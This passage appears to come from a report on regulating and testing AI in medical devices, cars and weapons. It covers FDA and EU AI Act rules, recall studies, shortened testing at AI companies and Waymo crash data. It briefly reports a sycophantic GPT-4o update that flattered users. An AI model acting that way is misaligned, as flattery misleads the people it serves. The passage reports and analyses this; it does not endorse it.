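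Comparing each new device with an older one can also allow performance to decline over time. Suppose, to simplify, that FDA accepted any model with an AUC no more than 0.02 below its predicate's. If five successive models each used the one before as the predicate, the fifth could have an AUC 0.10 lower than the original device's.

FDA has published recommendations specific to AI, but mostly as drafts. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that covers AI-enabled devices from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Developers should validate performance across representative populations and monitor for drift after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

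The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Chen (2026) wrote *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, and probably still is. In one list of planned documents, the FDA puts the final version on its "B-list", for guidance it will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance would contain recommendations, not legal duties.

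FDA has done less on monitoring. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties. Under existing rules, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred, generally within 30 days. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a model that misses a tumour, because the doctor may never learn of the miss and the software will appear to be working normally.

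On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors train. Developers would run benchmark tests, then confirm the results in clinical conditions. After release, they might have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model underneath it. This would help if the supplier changed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

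FDA also now reviews fewer products. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on *clinical decision support*, software that gives doctors recommendations about a patient. The guidance on whether such software counts as a device no longer discusses automation bias or how urgently the doctor must act, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Sepsis alerts raise both issues. FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said he planned a "deregulatory" approach to AI with more emphasis on monitoring after sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). However, a product that FDA never reviews has no approved level of performance to monitor it against.

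### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Developers must look for gaps in the data and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. For example, a company that trained a model on data from a university hospital and sold it to rural clinics would have to consider how the clinics' patients differ from the hospital's.

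Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, they must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. This stops them from relaxing the thresholds after a disappointing result, but they can still choose lenient ones at the start. The stated accuracy can also mislead buyers if the labels used to measure it are poor, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

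Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Together, the articles require more than US law does of driverless car companies, which have no general duty to look for declining performance.

These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance. Until they do, companies have little guidance on what "sufficiently representative" means in practice.

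The Act covers aircraft and cars only indirectly. Lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements. The Act does not cover military systems.

### Driving

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when a system's design cannot handle a situation, even though no part has broken. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. They fix known hazards, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, salt on a car's camera lens is an unknown hazard until somebody thinks of it or it causes a problem on the road.

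UL 4600 asks for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. The National Academies committee explains that each claim needs supporting evidence and reasoning. For example, a company that claims its cars stay out of deep water would need evidence that the cars can detect the water and that they stop when they detect it. Evidence about detection alone would not have revealed the fault in Waymo's flood recall, because the car had detected the water.

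Neither standard sets a pass mark for accuracy or miles driven. The Dutch research institute TNO (2025) considers both standards insufficient for AI that learns from data, and points out that the operating domain is hard to specify mathematically. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), gives carmakers guidance on AI, including how to manage data sets.

In the US, carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, but none of those standards covers how software should drive. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and since June 2025 they have had five days to report the most serious ones. The order did not require companies to report cars that passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, because those incidents were not crashes.

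Manufacturers must also notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. In practice, the company largely controls when that period begins. Waymo filed its school-bus recall almost six weeks after it decided on an urgent update.

The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles is one of the few rules with a numerical safety limit. It suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, but lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing that vehicles meet this limit takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 25 mph, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Nobody could drive that far before release, so manufacturers would have to rely heavily on simulation and analysis.

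In 2025, California proposed requiring light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles before a company could move to the next type of permit. Kalra and Paddock's test for reported crashes requires 32 times as many miles, all without a crash. California's minimum might expose frequent faults, but it is far too low to support any claim about rare ones.

Other new rules hold automated vehicles to the standard of a good driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A UN working party approved a draft global regulation in January 2026 that combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in use. These rules set how safe the vehicles must be and leave developers to work out which data they need to meet that standard.

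### Autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials review most new types of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before deployment.

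The directive sets no figure for errors or data coverage, and it would be hard to choose one. A hospital can use last year's patients to estimate what next year's will be like, but an army has few records that show what its next war will be like, and its enemy will deliberately look for conditions that the training data lack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, so a weapon that developers had little time to test may skip that review.

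### Rules for updates

Regulators also have to decide what happens when a developer changes an approved system. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service. Developers have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a controlled process, so the version in the aircraft remains the one they tested. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests if a weapon's behaviour changes, including through machine learning.

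FDA lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what results they must achieve. The manufacturer can then release any change that meets the plan, without a new application. FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and issued another final version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers both devices on the 510(k) route and those that need full approval. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that developers plan beforehand.

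Such plans can get repairs to hospitals much faster, but they only cover changes that the manufacturer foresaw. A plan for the Toronto kidney model might have allowed retraining on younger patients, but the team could have planned a test for the file formats only if it had known about them. A rule that requires further testing has the same limit if developers only repeat their old tests.

### Why most rules set no threshold

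To set a minimum for representativeness, a regulator would need to know the true distribution of conditions in use, and often nobody does. To set one for completeness, it would need a list of the conditions that matter. That list differs for every product, and even a long one would omit most possible inputs. The National Academies committee points out that the data act as the specification of a machine-learning component, and that nobody can collect an example of every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Developers have to assume that the model will behave sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples. How safe that assumption is depends on the model as well as the data.

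The acceptable error rate also differs between uses. EASA says in its September paper that the amount of evidence should increase with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. A single threshold for all uses would be too strict for that tool or too lenient for one whose output nobody checks.

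Strict rules can also lead to deaths if they keep a useful system from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for the extra tests, but it says rules can be badly calibrated "in either direction", which presumably includes rules that are too weak.

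The main objection is that developers end up setting their own standard. EASA lets the applicant define acceptable levels for measures such as robustness, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. Two companies could therefore submit very different evidence for the same kind of system. The more careful company would spend more money and probably report more gaps.

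*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI regulation with DO-178, the long-established standard for aircraft software, and takes the standard as proof that complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative thresholds. The comparison seems weaker than that because DO-178 sets no failure rate for software. It sets how thoroughly engineers must document and test their code, depending on how much harm a fault could do. For critical software, the tests must exercise every branch of the program. Engineers can count the branches because they wrote them, but they can't count the situations on a road. Pairwise coverage under LM-16 is probably the nearest equivalent, but it depends on which parameters someone has listed.

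On balance, a universal minimum for data coverage would be arbitrary, and developers could meet it by listing fewer cases to cover. Limits on outcomes, such as deaths per hour, are easier to justify but often impossible to verify before release. It seems most practical for developers to set their own thresholds before testing and for someone outside the company to accept or reject them. FDA's change plans and EASA's approval process both work this way.

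The outside reviewer then needs enough access and expertise to challenge the developer. VDE, a German engineering association, says the organisations that check high-risk systems under the AI Act may need to see the training and test data, which can include patients' personal records. Developers will need a legal basis for sharing those records. EASA's September paper advises aviation authorities to consider what expertise, documents and test evidence they need, and which parts someone else should assess. US federal rules give no outside reviewer this role before driverless cars are released, so the objection about self-made standards applies most strongly to those cars.

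## Does hurried deployment cause more failures?

A developer that sets its own safety thresholds usually also decides how long to test, and it may test for less time when a rival is about to launch. Critics of fast deployment argue that this competitive pressure leads to more failures. Their argument has several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that would support it | How the step could fail |
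|---|---|---|
| Pressure shortens data collection and testing | Schedules and test records from projects under more and less pressure | Automation may let a team run the same tests in less time |
| Rare cases stay uncovered | Coverage measured in short and long projects | Extra months may add only more common cases |
| Uncovered cases cause failures in use | Failures traced to cases missing from the data or the tests | The cause may be bad labels, a design rule or broken hardware |

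Hurrying most reduces a test set's coverage of moderately rare cases. If a random test set misses a certain kind of case with probability $q$, a set twice as large misses it with probability $q^2$, so doubling the set raises the chance of including one by $q - q^2$, which is at most 25 percentage points. Team A's thousand images had a 37 percent chance of containing no foggy nights, and another thousand would have cut that to 14 percent. For a condition a hundred times rarer, the second thousand raises the chance of including it only from 1 to 2 percent. A team that needs the rarest cases has to search for them deliberately, however much time it has.

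### Two studies of recalled medical devices

The best statistics are for medical devices, because the FDA publishes lists of both AI devices and recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 cleared devices to the recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events.

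Of the 182 events, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices on the 510(k) route. That share is probably somewhat inflated, because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared a year ago can't have had a recall in its third year. The researchers' survival estimates, which avoid this problem, imply that manufacturers recalled 3.4 percent of devices for the first time in the first year, then about 1.6 percent a year in the next two years and 0.9 percent a year in the two after that. The risk does seem highest in the first year. One would expect this pattern after either rushed or careful testing, since any fault present at launch tends to appear once people start using the product.

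The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster, but say this needs further study. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

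Public companies could have more recalls for reasons other than investor pressure. They probably sell more units of each product, so more people could notice a fault, and they may make more scanners and other hardware. The analysis adjusted for validation, type of company, medical specialty and whether FDA cleared the device before 2020, but not for sales or hardware. Lee and colleagues also report that 97 percent of recalled devices from smaller public companies lacked validation, compared with 40 percent of those from private companies. That difference fits with investor pressure, but it is hard to interpret without the same figures for devices that were never recalled.

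Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied nearly the same products and got a much weaker result.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Quantity modelled | Odds of any recall | Time until recall |
| Other factors in the model | Type of company, clearance period, specialty | More than 30 candidates, including hardware and reported problems |
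| Result for missing evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, a device with missing study information had a 39 percent higher risk of recall than one with a clinical study. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe an increased risk because they required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1.

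The raw numbers in the two studies are similar. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of devices with no clinical study, 7.2 percent of those with missing information, and 2.6 percent of those with a study. Combining the first two groups gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues found. The studies therefore disagree mostly because they analyzed their data differently.

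Hardware may explain part of the link between missing clinical studies and recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1 percent of standalone software. A scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault, which more training data would not have prevented. If products with hardware also lack clinical studies more often, an analysis that doesn't account for hardware will overstate the effect of the missing studies.

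But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after release and for safety notices in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, and arguably they should have left both out. Such a notice is close to being a recall itself. And if skipping a clinical study leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, then adjusting for the problems hides part of the effect. The model was also designed to pull weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with 43 recalls and so many factors. So the ratio of 2.8 could be too high and 1.39 too low.

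Neither group measured haste or data coverage. A company can spend years on a product without publishing a clinical study, or run a study on stored scans in a few weeks. FDA's public summaries may also leave out tests the company ran. Ren and colleagues found that the most frequently reported problems among recalled devices concerned usage, including people using the device in ways the manufacturer had not expected. They suggest this may happen when hospitals use a device in settings unlike the original ones. That would be a coverage problem, but poor instructions could also lead to unexpected use.

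Recalls are also an imperfect count of failures, because a company that monitors its products closely will find more faults to correct. Overall, AI devices do not seem especially prone to recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share recalled at 5.8 percent, lower than for other devices on the 510(k) route. Much of that difference may arise because many AI products have no moving parts.

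### Competition between armed forces

In military AI, there is better evidence of pressure to deploy quickly than of failures caused by that pressure. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the danger of competition is that countries will cut corners on safety to field systems first. Each side might prefer that both test thoroughly, but neither can see how long the other is testing, and the side that waits may face a working weapon without having one of its own.

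In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The office oversees tests of new weapons under realistic conditions and reports on them to Congress. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and got in the way of delivering weapons quickly. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut leaves fewer people outside those services to question a test plan that omits bad weather or enemy jamming.

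The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of making the latest commercial AI models available to the department within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned systems. The 30-day goal is direct evidence of time pressure, so it supports the first step of the argument better than an outsider's impression would. But it covers general-purpose models, which many people will use to write reports rather than choose targets. The developers have also tested these models before release, though mostly not for military work.

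The officials have a point about delay, because an enemy changes its tactics and its jamming, and test data can go out of date during a long trial. A weapon that passed five years of tests might meet conditions that none of them included. Fielding a weapon sooner and updating it often could cover the conditions of the actual war better than a longer trial would. However, errors in the first version would harm the soldiers and civilians near it, and armed forces publish little about such errors. Without something like public crash reports or recall records, outsiders can't tell whether systems fielded quickly fail more often.

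### Testing time at AI companies

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest general-purpose language models for dangerous capabilities, compared with months previously. According to the report, GPT-4's testers had six months before its 2023 launch, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from it.

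OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could plausibly speed up testing on a fixed set of questions, which a computer can run overnight, but it is less likely to speed up red-teaming, where a person needs time to notice something odd and follow it up. A few days of testing might miss a problem like the one the tester took two months to find in GPT-4, although that is only one person's recollection.

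These accounts support the claim that testing periods got shorter, at least at one company in 2025. They don't show that more failures followed. The best-documented failure of that spring, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, is weak evidence that short testing was to blame. OpenAI had no tests for sycophancy, so another month of the same tests would probably not have helped. But a company under less pressure might have taken the time to find out why its expert testers were uneasy.

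### Waymo's crash rate

If a system already does better than people, delaying it for more tests also leads to deaths. Waymo's driverless cars are the main example. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers, appears to be the most recent peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars were in significantly fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployments or serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were down 96 percent (87 to 99). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

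Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles. They imply about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95 percent. The company leaves a crash out of this count if it can't get the police report in time, so the true number may be higher. Three more would lower the reduction to 90 percent. Crashes with any injury were down 82 percent. That figure assumes that the police never hear about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that assumption, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

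The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, compared the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers. Because driverless car companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

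The choice of human drivers for comparison makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, from police reports for the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's figures and 76 percent fewer on Teoh and colleagues' figures. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, however, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent.

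Empty cars also make the results look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes studied, compared with 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. The figure was 44 percent when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo reports only seven crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93.

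### What the critics dispute

Some of the public disagreement arises because people are talking about different outcomes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. In a reply, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* cites a serious-injury rate about one-tenth that of human drivers. The injury evidence is strong enough to support the reply, at least for the roads where Waymo drives, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo's death rate is lower. Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles to judge that. At the 2013 human rate, a billion miles would bring about 11 deaths, and a fleet would need five or fewer to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower.

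Koopman adds that most of the data come from places with relatively good driving conditions. A crash rate is an average, so, like an average test score, it can improve greatly even if the cars remain worse than people in snow or at dusk. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk. That study mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, and it may be weak evidence about Waymo's current fleet. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, but calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles the cars drove at night. Waymo could easily resolve this by publishing its mileage by light and weather.

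Crash counts also omit dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions cars that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bike lanes. Hurried testing might leave specific gaps like these, and a fleet could have many of them and still crash much less than human drivers, who drink, speed and look at their phones.

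A few critics claim that the cars are more dangerous. Impact NYC reported a higher rate of serious crashes for Waymo than for New York's existing for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller rejects that claim in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo counts about three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the claim could be true only if the for-hire fleet had fewer than one per 90 million miles. That is hard to believe unless the two sides define a serious crash differently.

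Waymo's record shows that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers overall, but it is poor evidence about hurried deployment because Waymo tested for years before offering rides to the public. General Motors' Cruise, which expanded faster, is a more useful comparison. Cruise had three police-reportable driverless crashes in 2022 and 38 in 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company stopped driverless service. But its mileage also grew, and Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish little or no mileage data. The crash counts are therefore not enough to determine whether Cruise's cars became more dangerous as the service grew.

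### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They estimated that early release would save more lives under nearly all of the hundreds of different assumptions they tested, and that the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Some of the difference comes from replacing human drivers sooner, and some from the assumption that the cars improve as they drive more miles.

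The result also depends on knowing when the cars are 10 percent safer. Demonstrating such a difference in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating it in reported crashes would take about 290 million miles, which a large fleet could drive, but not before release. A regulator following this advice would therefore have to rely on an estimate, and the cars might turn out to be worse than human drivers.

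Early failures can also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues write that the crashes involving Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes. If one bad crash sets the industry back by several years, a release that looked likely to save lives may lead to more deaths overall. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

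Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month. If it paused today and people drove all those miles instead, at the human crash rate that Waymo uses, there would be roughly 3.4 more crashes with serious injuries each month. At the 2013 death rate, there would also be about one more death every five months, even assuming that Waymo's cars never kill anyone. The true increases are probably smaller, because Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles do, according to Streetsblog. A narrower pause, such as keeping cars off the road in one city while school buses are running, would add a small fraction of these crashes and deaths.

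This makes an all-or-nothing choice between releasing a system and holding it back look unwise. While a fleet is small, a few extra months of testing lead to few additional deaths, because the fleet would not have replaced many human drivers. With a larger fleet, delay does more harm, but so can an undiscovered fault. Waiting also does little to reveal cases that nobody has listed, like salt on the lens, which may be found only in a small release with close monitoring.

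### Who bears the risk of learning in use?

Pedestrians and cyclists around a driverless car, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to be involved. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who compares this with cancer drug trials, where a company can't escape the rules by arguing that patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the case for faster deployment compelling. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part and can leave, and independent monitors can often stop the trial if too many people are harmed, but pedestrians have no such protection from a car with new software.

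Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, and we let learners practise on public roads because they can't learn otherwise. But a learner's mistake affects one car, while a faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars within days. A good update can remove it just as quickly.

Early in a deployment, small numbers of crashes make it hard to tell who is at risk. In the IIHS data, collisions with cyclists were the only crash type with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set now shows 86 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists, but collecting enough data to tell took tens of millions of miles of driving on roads shared with cyclists.

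In medicine, the patients whom the data covers least well may gain least from an early release. Suppose a model examines 99,000 patients with common forms of a disease and 1,000 with a rare form, and doctors alone would miss the disease in 5 percent of each group. If the model lowers that rate to 3 percent for the common forms but raises it to 20 percent for the rare one, the total number of missed patients falls from 5,000 to 3,170, but patients with the rare form become four times as likely to be missed. If a hospital can recognise those patients in time, it could avoid much of this harm by keeping doctors in charge of them until the model improves.

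Developers can reduce the risk to bystanders in the same way, by keeping a system out of situations where it has a known fault. This costs developers money, and the bystanders it would protect often have no say. When Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads during school-bus hours, children getting off the buses bore the risk that its repair would fail.
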